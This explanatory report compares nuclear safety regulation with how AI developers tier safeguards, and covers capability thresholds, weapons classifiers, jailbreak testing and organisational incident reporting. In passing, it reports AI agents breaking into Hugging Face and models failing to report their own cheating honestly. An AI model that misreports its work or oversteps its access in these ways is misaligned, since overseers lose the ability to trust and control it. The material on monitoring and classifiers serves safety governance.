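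The clearest example is the target for people who live near a nuclear site. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, started from the broadly acceptable yearly risk of death, 1 in a million. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that corresponds to 0.02 mSv a year. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, 130 times as much. Canadian and Japanese operators typically work to between 0.1 and 0.3 mSv a year.

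Inspectors are meant to stop asking for improvements at 0.02 mSv, but Fingleton found that companies treat that level as a target. The industry can never finish reducing doses if each reduction leads to a stricter target. In 2006, the regulator lowered some of its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

Fingleton gives several examples of the resulting costs and of one company that avoided them:

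- During the assessment of a reactor design from Hitachi-GE, the company added expensive air filters that reduced doses by a ten-thousandth of the legal limit.
- Some inspectors questioned how the same reactor would lift its used fuel. One alternative needed a ramp 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after much time and money had gone into the challenge.
- The Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for less demanding earthquake protection on a new building, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

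The filters show how small the benefits can be. A ten-thousandth of the public limit is 0.0001 mSv, which under the linear model carries a 1 in 200 million chance of death per year. If the filters spared 100,000 neighbours that dose each year, they would prevent one death every 2,000 years. At £2 million a life, that is worth £1,000 a year. Even this estimate is doubtful, because international radiation experts warn against multiplying tiny doses by large populations to count deaths.

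These examples show that excessive caution happens, but not how common it is, because the taskforce chose them to illustrate a problem. A fair estimate would need a sample of safety decisions, including those where an inspector's stubbornness prevented an accident. The cases are also hard to check because Fingleton left the supporting evidence out of the main text, partly so that people could speak openly.

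### What would change in British law

Fingleton wanted the government, rather than the regulator, to define how much nuclear risk is tolerable. The regulator would then presume that a company had done enough once a risk was broadly acceptable, unless there were compelling reasons to think otherwise. At present, companies must still make cheap improvements even when a risk is already broadly acceptable.

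The taskforce also wanted to replace ALARP's gross disproportion test with a test of whether a safeguard is proportionate, given the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people at risk and the cost. The new test would also take into account whether the safeguard might prevent a desirable activity. This last factor needs careful limits, because almost any expensive safeguard could threaten a project that is already short of money.

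In March 2026, the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) set out how the government would carry out the 47 recommendations, all of which it had accepted in principle. It will not follow all of them exactly, as Minhinick points out in a commentary from the law firm Burges Salmon, also titled *Building our nuclear nation*. On this one, the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation rather than abolish the test. A definition would be useful, because the government's own document describes the test backwards, as whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost.

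The industry and its regulator both support the reforms. According to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* (2026), Tom Greatrex of the Nuclear Industry Association called them the most important way to cut the time and cost of building. The government mainly argues that delay also does harm, because Britain burns fossil fuels while it waits for new reactors. It says legal dose limits will stay and the changes will not reduce protection for workers or the public.

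Critics doubt that everything can get cheaper and faster without some loss of safety. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), argue that the government relies on assumption instead of evidence, denies the trade-offs, and never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. The taskforce did take the commitment to nuclear power as given. This weakens the argument from delay, because the harm of waiting for a reactor depends on what else could supply the electricity.

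In Salisbury CND's *Sophie Bolt (CND)* (2026), the head of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament objects more bluntly that the rules exist because nuclear power is inherently dangerous, and cites Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Those accidents are poor evidence about the 0.02 mSv target, which concerns normal operation, but better evidence against a general instruction to be less cautious, which inspectors may also apply to accident prevention.

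*A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, raises a different concern, that the reforms may make the regulator less independent. The government plans to let the regulator consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions. Elected ministers have a good claim to decide how much risk society should bear, but their wish to see the power stations built may bias their judgment.

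### How far the reforms have got

The government planned to have an expert panel report on tolerable risk by June 2026, consult on the legal definition that summer, and settle it by the end of the year. At the end of September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported a think tank's finding that there had been significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

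The regulator has moved faster on changes that need no legislation. It has published new guidance intended to make safety cases clearer and more proportionate, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). In September it published a policy explaining that "good practice" guides inspectors' judgement but is not prescribed by law. It consulted on its main safety principles over the summer, and nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

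A planned Nuclear Regulation Bill may bring larger changes. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* lists the recommendations on tolerable risk and proportionality among those the bill might include. In late November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that the government still aimed to finish the overhaul by the end of 2027.

### Applying the method to AI

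AI developers have a harder version of the Davis-Besse problem. In a September 2026 paper that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues explain that classical risk assessment needs failure modes that engineers can list in advance. Language models work in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide the error, and make decisions by a logic that people cannot read. A triage assistant that misses a heart attack still writes a fluent, reassuring reply, so its failure is harder to notice than a diesel generator's failure to start.

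Common causes are also harder to avoid when many products share one model. Suppose 100 clinics each use a triage assistant with a 1% yearly chance of developing a serious fault. On average, one clinic a year has a fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more clinics have one in the same year is about 1 in 13 million. If every assistant runs on the same model and all the faults come from that model, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 clinics have a fault at once. Hospitals would then find it much harder to cope with the extra patients than if only one clinic were affected.

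An AI checker can also share faults with the system it checks, because both models may have learnt the same thing wrongly. A weaker checker that is built differently, such as a short list of fixed rules, might catch more of the errors that matter, for the same reason that the steam-driven pump was a better choice than a third generator.

Critics of nuclear comparisons argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, is harder to detect and develops less predictably. Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two differ. Finding out why a nuclear method fails for AI shows what a replacement must do.

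Jackson and colleagues describe one of several adaptations, in which Wisakanto and colleagues replace the list of broken parts with a list of a system's aspects: its capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and what it could affect. Assessors trace paths from these aspects to harm and from harm back to the aspects, considering the dangers of the system's competence as well as its incompetence. They then place each risk in a band and record their assumptions, because there is too little failure data to estimate a precise probability.

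Murray and colleagues use a method closer to an event tree. They choose representative scenarios, such as a type of cyberattack, and estimate how often someone attempts it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm follows. They first estimate the risk without AI, then use test results and expert judgement to estimate how much a model adds. For example, if 200 attacks a year each had a 5% chance of success, and each successful attack did $2 million of damage, the expected damage would be $20 million a year. A model that raised the chance of success to 8% would add $12 million a year.

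A model's test score is only one input to such a calculation. Touzet and colleagues stress that capabilities are a source of risk, not a measure of it, because harm also depends on who uses the model and against whom. They suggest that regulators require developers to model their risks, have independent experts audit the results, and compare those results with limits set in advance.

### What the workshop left unsolved

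Most current AI risk models treat their estimates as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if the same underlying skill decides all five. Modelling these connections takes a lot of work, because ten estimates have 45 pairs that might be related, and experts would have to guess many of those relationships too.

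Another difficulty is that assessors can model only some of the ways an AI system might cause a catastrophe, so their totals may be closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate. A regulator who compares a lower bound with a safety limit could approve a system whose risk is well above the limit. Attackers and defenders also change their methods, but most models describe one attack against one fixed defence. The workshop's participants generally favoured updating a risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, instead of only on fixed dates.

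Nobody can yet check these risk models against the catastrophes they describe, because those have not happened. Developers can test some parts of a model, for instance by running trials to measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the model's estimate. For other parts they rely on experts, who are scarce and often disagree. Some researchers use language models to simulate experts, which is cheaper but somewhat circular, because AI systems are then judging the danger of similar systems.

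Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions rather than searching for one correct model. Two models might give tenfold different estimates of the damage from AI-assisted attacks and still both rank suspending suspicious accounts above adding another filter as a way to reduce it. A developer could use that shared ranking to decide which safeguard to fund next, but would need a much better estimate of the total damage to decide whether to release the system.

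## How frontier AI developers tier their safeguards

Developers of frontier models usually choose their safeguards, and decide whether to release a model, based on what the model can do rather than an estimate of the total damage it might do. A developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes a capability threshold, the level at which that ability would call for more protection. The developer then tests each new model and applies stronger safeguards to any model that reaches the threshold.

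The thresholds assign models to risk tiers based only on failures that could do enormous harm. Minor errors, such as garbled meeting notes, do not count toward a threshold, however frequent they are.

Developers test at intervals, so they need some warning before a model crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes lower "alert thresholds" for this purpose. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and scores can rise by up to 15 points between rounds of testing. An alert at 65 would come in time, but one at 75 could come too late, because a model might go from 74 to 89. Testers also have to give the model the tools and computing time that an attacker might give it, or they will underestimate its abilities.

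### Three frameworks compared

The other two leading American developers have similar documents, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026. In September, however, it was still applying the 2025 thresholds.

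| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Domains | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
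| Thresholds | Two for weapons, one for sabotage, one for automated research | "High" and "Critical" in each domain | "Critical" levels in every domain, lower "tracked" levels in two |
| What they trigger | Safeguards Anthropic plans for itself, and stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A review of the remaining risk before release; at critical levels, also a safety case and a recommended level of security |
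| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and an outside trust | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | An unnamed "governance function" |

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks and deals with other kinds of misuse under separate rules. OpenAI does have a cyberattack threshold, and in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it used that threshold to place a model at its Critical level for the first time. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model's tier therefore depends partly on which dangers its developer has chosen to list.

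Google weighs the downsides of protection against the danger more openly than the others. It recommends levels of security against theft of a model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. For a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks, Google recommends a little more than level 2, because it reasons that automated defences could limit the damage from a theft and that stricter security would slow innovation. For a model that could replace any team of Google's own AI researchers, it recommends level 4, which should withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers, but it adds that the whole industry would have to do the same.

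### Anthropic's promise to pause

A threshold protects people only if there are consequences when the developer cannot provide the required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what competitors do from the stricter ones it thinks the whole industry needs, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has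 not yet arisen.

The argument depends on how much a pause by one developer would worsen the others' behaviour. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 9.6%. If one of them stops, the total falls to about 7.8%. To cancel that benefit, the pause would have to raise the risk from each of the other four to about 2.5%. This could happen if, for instance, the others had relied on the paused developer's safety research, but Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of the effect.

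Anthropic still commits to delay in some cases, all of which depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model past its automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no one else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The first condition may rarely apply. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

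Critics objected to both the new terms and the change itself. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay announcing these steps, that nobody can reduce AI's risks "to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small. Because Anthropic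 can resume whenever it likes, the delay is a weaker assurance than its old commitment, which was meant to hold when pausing was expensive.

### Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

A model reaches Anthropic's lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached this threshold.

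At this threshold, Anthropic promises several safeguards:

- classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers
- controls on who can get an exemption from that screening, for example for legitimate research
- continual testing for jailbreaks, including rewards for outsiders who find them
- security controls against theft of the weights

The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. Only a small number of specialists, perhaps hundreds, can currently guide such a weapon's development from start to finish. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of those specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and scientists with recent doctorates from leading universities.

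In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. If the tests missed a jump, the lower tier's safeguards would still offer some protection, although Anthropic did not design them to stop a team of that calibre.

At the higher threshold, where failure could kill millions, Anthropic commits to much less than it recommends for the industry. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise governments on detecting them. For the industry, it recommends protection good enough that even well-funded groups would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen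 weights, which would probably require RAND's level 4.

### A threshold that is hard to read

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. One way to reach it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings what would previously have taken two. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had each been growing threefold a year, effective computing power would have been growing ninefold a year. Doubling the pace would mean growth of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year.

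According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's confidential figures and calculated that progress had already sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In its report on Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met the threshold.

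A factor of 1.97 is hardly less dangerous than a factor of 2, but Anthropic's obligations change at 2. Past that threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats from staff and from AI systems. It must also get outside review of any risk report it heavily redacts. A close call would matter less if the obligations increased in smaller steps, and Anthropic's policy mentions earlier thresholds with lighter requirements as a possible addition.

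### What targeted safeguards cost

Newer versions of the classifiers that protect against chemical and biological weapons need much less computing and cause fewer refusals of ordinary requests. The first version, which Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and caused it to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests. For the version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), the figures were about 1% and 0.05%.

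Much of the reduction in computing comes from checking exchanges in two stages. A check that uses very little computing covers every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. If the stronger classifier needs half as much computing as the model's reply, running it on every exchange would add 50% to the computing used for replies, while running it on one exchange in a hundred would add 0.5%.

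A refusal rate of 0.05% still means 5,000 refusals in 10 million requests. If 100 of the 10 million requests are dangerous and the classifier also blocks all of those, about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Biologists and chemists will be affected most, which is why exemptions for trusted users matter.

The classifiers add little computing and refuse few requests because they screen so few subjects. If a developer built a similar filter for each of 200 kinds of failure, and the effects simply added up, it would triple its computing bill and refuse up to one request in ten. That might be justified to prevent a pandemic, but not to prevent spelling mistakes. Broader monitoring does seem to require more computing. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the monitoring OpenAI introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face at about 20%, although that monitoring does a different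 job.

Developers also need people or machines to keep attacking their classifiers. In October 2026, Anthropic finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers, nearly three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic wanted the system to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme combined, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The change reportedly cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This approach suits models whose weights anyone can download, because users can run them without the developer's filters.

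But removing the material erased only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%. The removal also makes the model less useful to people who defend computer systems, because they look for many of the same flaws. A classifier can make exceptions for them, but removing the material affects every user.

### Ability without likelihood

The main criticism of these tiers is that they are based on what a model can do, which is only one source of risk. Suppose two developers have equally capable models. One gives its model to 50 vetted laboratories, and the other lets anyone download the weights. Both models cross the same threshold, but the downloadable one carries far more risk.

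Developers do consider such differences after a model has crossed a threshold. Google considers the scale of the release, the strength of the safeguards and how often people have attempted misuse. It also considers competitors' models, because releasing one more model may add little danger if others that are equally capable and poorly protected are already public. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and then none of them has to improve. At Anthropic, when this kind of argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, must approve the risk report.

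None of the three frameworks states what probability of harm would be too high, but they are more specific about severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But its safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. OpenAI tried to strengthen this standard in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A critique of that version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally does not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

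Verbal estimates can hide large disagreements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 75%, which leaves a 0.25% chance of misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain. Another might read them as 10% and 50%, which leaves 5%. The two readers could agree with every sentence in the report even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 20.

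### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The paper gives quotations and reasons for each company's score on each criterion.

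Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could check.

A company that combined the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54% overall. This is a good reason to doubt that the difficulty of the subject alone explains the low scores, since some companies had already done much of what others lacked. The exception was risk analysis, which includes setting a tolerance, where even the combined best practices would have scored only 39%.

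The scores measure written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice. They also involve judgement, and SaferAI both created the benchmark and did the grading. It graded the version of OpenAI's framework shown in the table above, but earlier versions of Google's and Anthropic's frameworks. Google has since added its tracked levels, and Anthropic has given up its commitment to pause.

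### From a tolerance to a threshold

Stelling and colleagues want each company to state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then turn that limit into two measurable indicators, one for how dangerous the model is and one for how well the safeguards work. When the danger indicator reaches a set level, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching level. If it cannot, the company pauses.

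For example, a developer might accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model's help leads to a mass-casualty attack. Suppose 20 groups a year would seek that help, and tests suggest it would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 200.

1. Without safeguards, the model would add about 20 × 1/200 = 0.1 attacks a year.
2. To get down to 0.001, the safeguards must stop 99% of the groups. This figure has to describe whole groups, because each group can try many prompts.
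3. If a new model doubles the help that each group gets, the safeguards must stop 99.5%.
4. If the developer can show only that they stop 95%, the risk is five times its limit, and it should not release the model.

The calculation shows how much stronger the safeguards must become as the model improves, which a threshold alone does not.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that companies should define how much risk is too much and use that to help set capability thresholds. They think companies should still rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions, because those are easier to evaluate reliably.

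### Whether the probabilities are good enough

Defenders of the current approach reply that nobody can estimate these probabilities well. The number of groups in the example is a guess. With 2 groups, the safeguards would need to stop only 90% of them, but with 200 they would need to stop 99.9%. A developer under pressure to release could pick the number that suited it, and the result would look more scientific than it was. The difficulties in adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI support this reply. Google accepts that its assessments are partly subjective, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

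Stelling and colleagues answer that a company sets a risk tolerance whether or not it writes one down, because its choice of safeguards implies one. A developer that releases a model whose safeguards stop 95% of groups has accepted whatever risk comes from the other 5%. If the tolerance is unstated, outsiders have a harder time challenging it or noticing when the company relaxes it. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026 and its threshold for novel weapons in May. It gave reasons each time, but without a stated tolerance, readers cannot easily tell whether a revision allows more risk.

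Every release implies some tolerance for risk, though the developer may not know what it is. A limit can be useful even when nobody can directly measure compliance with it. Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours, a rate no test could confirm, and use the limit to decide how much work each system needs. AI developers could do the same by publishing a tolerance, the assumptions that connect it to their capability thresholds, and a range for each uncertain number. Where a range is wide, they should choose safeguards for its dangerous end, at least when the possible harm is catastrophic.

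The law currently gives companies a reason to stay vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the framework it published, and a company is less likely to violate a promise that has no number in it. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate documents for their legal duties. If a regulator set the risk tolerance, it would remove some of this incentive, and the company selling the model would no longer decide alone how much risk everyone else should bear. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether a developer's safety argument is adequate.

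## Building an organisation that ranks and reports risk

A risk rating or capability threshold protects people only if staff act on it in their ordinary work. Someone has to keep the list of systems up to date, report errors, and move money when the ranking changes. NIST groups this work under Govern, one of the four functions of its AI framework. The other three, Map, Measure and Manage, cover finding, assessing and dealing with risks.

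NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes Govern as the function most organisations would set up first. It lists 19 outcomes for Govern, from keeping an inventory of AI systems to planning for failures in a supplier's model. Govern also covers risk culture, an organisation's shared habits for noticing, reporting, ranking and acting on risk.

### Tolerance, list and owners

The routine starts with leaders stating how much risk they will tolerate. In its playbook for the framework, NIST suggests that executives declare this limit themselves, then give each level of management the power and resources to stay within it. If they don't, each team will apply its own tolerance, probably without noticing.

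A useful statement of risk tolerance is specific enough that people can tell when it has been breached. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2023), NIST's guide to managing technology risk across an enterprise, gives the example of a university that tolerates losing up to 10% of its students' laptops. Preventing the losses would probably cost more than the laptops. The university tolerates them only if it bans sensitive data from the machines, which rules out the more expensive loss in advance. The clinics' error budgets work the same way, allowing many garbled replies but no case that the triage assistant closes on its own.

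NIST published a draft revision of this guide in October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. NIST says the draft updates the sections on risk culture and risk capacity. Risk capacity usually means the largest loss an organisation could survive, and it can be lower than the organisation's risk tolerance. For example, the owners of a clinic chain may be willing to risk a £5 million claim when the chain has only £2 million to pay it.

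Next, the organisation lists its AI systems. NIST's playbook recommends listing every system, or at least the high-risk ones, and making a named person or team responsible for the list. The shorter list can miss high-risk systems, because nobody can assess a system they don't know about. If a doctor pastes patients' letters into a free chatbot, the clinics have a fourth AI system, which may be riskier than the summariser. The clinics would probably discover more of these tools by promising not to punish staff who declare them than by banning them.

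Each system also needs an owner, one person who answers for its risk. Quinn and colleagues assign risk owners to individual systems and have information about each system's risks passed up to senior managers. The owner should be able to change how the organisation uses the system. If the head of IT owns the triage assistant but the head of nursing decides how many nurses are on duty, the owner can't provide the most important safeguard.

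### Who may accept which risk

Under Govern, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, but no chief executive can consider every garbled reply. The organisation therefore needs a written rule about who may accept what. The clinics' rule might look like this:

| Residual risk of the system | Who may accept it | When the acceptance expires |
|---|---|---|
| Under £5,000 of expected harm a year, and no plausible serious injury | The system's owner | After 12 months |
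| £5,000 to £50,000, or a plausible serious injury | The medical director | After 6 months |
| Over £50,000, or a plausible death | The board | After 3 months |
| Above the clinics' stated tolerance | Nobody | – |

The limits apply to a system's total risk. Otherwise an owner could split a £40,000 risk into ten risks of £4,000 and accept them all. Under the rule, the worst plausible outcome also counts, because the estimated likelihood may be wrong.

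### Budgets and independent checks

Budgets then have to follow the ranking. The October draft relies on risk registers, which are running lists of risks with their ratings and owners. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, explains how these registers feed into one risk profile for the whole enterprise. This requires units to describe their risks in comparable terms. The clinics' board could then compare £50,000 of expected harm from the triage assistant with £20,000 from a faulty boiler. The register should record harm to patients separately from the clinics' own losses.

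If the clinics set their safety budget every January, a problem that a nurse discovers in February could wait eleven months for money. A simple remedy is to hold back a tenth of the budget for new findings.

Someone independent should check the ratings. NIST's playbook suggests separating the management of testing from the management of development, partly to counter groupthink and people's reluctance to abandon a project that has cost a lot. Some industries have three "lines of defense", with separate teams for development, risk management and auditing. NIST accepts that this may be impractical for smaller organisations. An alternative is "effective challenge", in which experts question decisions and have enough standing to change them. A small chain of clinics could swap reviewers with a neighbouring chain.

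### From a near miss to a new budget

Govern also includes practices for identifying incidents and sharing information about them. Suppose a patient tells the triage assistant, "I have a heavy weight on my chest." The rule that sends chest pain cases to a human looks for the word "pain", so it misses her message, and the assistant suggests a routine appointment. A nurse making follow-up calls that afternoon hears her symptoms and sends an ambulance in time.

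1. **Report.** The nurse spends three minutes on a form, recording what the patient wrote and what the assistant suggested. The form doesn't ask whose fault it was.
2. **Contain.** The assistant's owner reads the report that day and changes the rule so that any message containing "chest" goes to a human. The nurses now have to read about a lot of coughs, but the change takes ten minutes.
3. **Search.** The safety team looks for similar wording in the past year's cases. It finds nine urgent patients whom the assistant sent home and nobody had counted. The clinics knew of ten such errors, so the total is at least 19.
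4. **Re-rate.** The clinics' yearly limit for this failure is ten. Under their own rule, nurses must now review every "not urgent" suggestion until the problem is under control.
5. **Move money.** One error in 50 causes a serious injury, which the clinics value at £200,000, so each error carries £4,000 of expected harm. For £10,000 a year, the vendor can supply a filter that would catch six of the nine newly found errors without sending every cough to a nurse. That would prevent £24,000 of harm. The clinics had set aside £10,000 for chatbot improvements that would prevent £6,000, so the board moves the money.
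6. **Check.** Testers send the assistant 200 invented messages that describe heart attacks in everyday words. Once the filter performs well enough, the full review ends, and the safety team tells the nurse what changed.

### Why reporting comes first

If the nurse had kept quiet, the clinics would have continued to believe there were ten errors. A register can also rank risks in the wrong order when some people report more honestly than others. Suppose the triage assistant causes £160,000 of expected harm a year and the chatbot £20,000. Staff report every chatbot error, but the nurses have seen a colleague punished over triage and report only one triage error in ten. The register then shows £16,000 for the assistant and £20,000 for the chatbot, so the chatbot appears to be the bigger problem.

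In a 1996 study of eight hospital nursing units, the psychologist Amy Edmondson found that units whose nurses rated their managers more highly had higher recorded rates of medication errors. Her explanation was that nurses in these units felt safer admitting mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, but a 2008 study of 38 American construction contractors by Tahira Probst and colleagues supports her explanation. Contractors with a poor safety climate had left 81% of eligible injuries out of their official records, compared with 47% for contractors with a good one.

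An organisation can estimate how many errors it is missing by counting them in two ways. Suppose hospital staff report 30 medication errors in a year, auditors checking patients' records find 20, and six errors appear on both lists. Staff reported six of the auditors' 20 errors, or 30%. If they reported the same share of all errors, the true total is about 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100. The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent. If staff and auditors tend to notice the same obvious errors, the total is probably higher.

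Organisations can't rely on AI agents to report their own failures, as the UK's AI Security Institute found when it asked models whether they had cheated.

### Confidential reporting and just culture

American aviation built a national reporting system after a crash that better information sharing might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

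Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. In return, the FAA generally won't fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Organisations that use AI, such as the clinics, appear to have no comparable system. After its workshop on AI incidents, NIST listed remaining tasks that included updating its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare.

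The FAA's bargain is an example of what safety specialists call a just culture, in which an organisation treats honest error differently from recklessness. The clinics should ask what made it easy for a nurse to misread one message during a busy hour, but discipline may be appropriate for a nurse who approves 200 suggestions without opening any of them. A common test is whether another competent person in the same position might well have done the same thing. If every nurse skips messages because the rota allows four seconds per message, the clinics should change the rota.

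This approach has drawbacks. Confidentiality can stop an injured patient from finding out what went wrong. Managers can also abuse the distinction by calling an embarrassing mistake reckless, which is a good reason to let a panel that includes front-line staff decide which mistakes were reckless.

Nuclear specialists adopted the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group used it in its report on the accident that year. Under the group's 1991 definition, safety issues at a nuclear plant receive "the attention warranted by their significance", which is close to a definition of allocating effort in proportion to risk.

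The group at first put most of the blame on Chernobyl's operators, but in 1992 it gave more weight to the reactor's design and to a warning that nobody had acted on. Tests at another plant in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers knew about this but had not fixed it, and Chernobyl's operators did not understand the danger. A reporting system has to make someone responsible for acting on each report, or known dangers will go unfixed as this one did.

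### Zero-accident targets

A zero-failure goal could discourage reporting, because anyone who reports a failure spoils the record. Suppose each member of a 20-person building crew will get a £500 bonus if nobody reports an injury this quarter. A worker who reports a sprained wrist would cost the crew £10,000 in bonuses.

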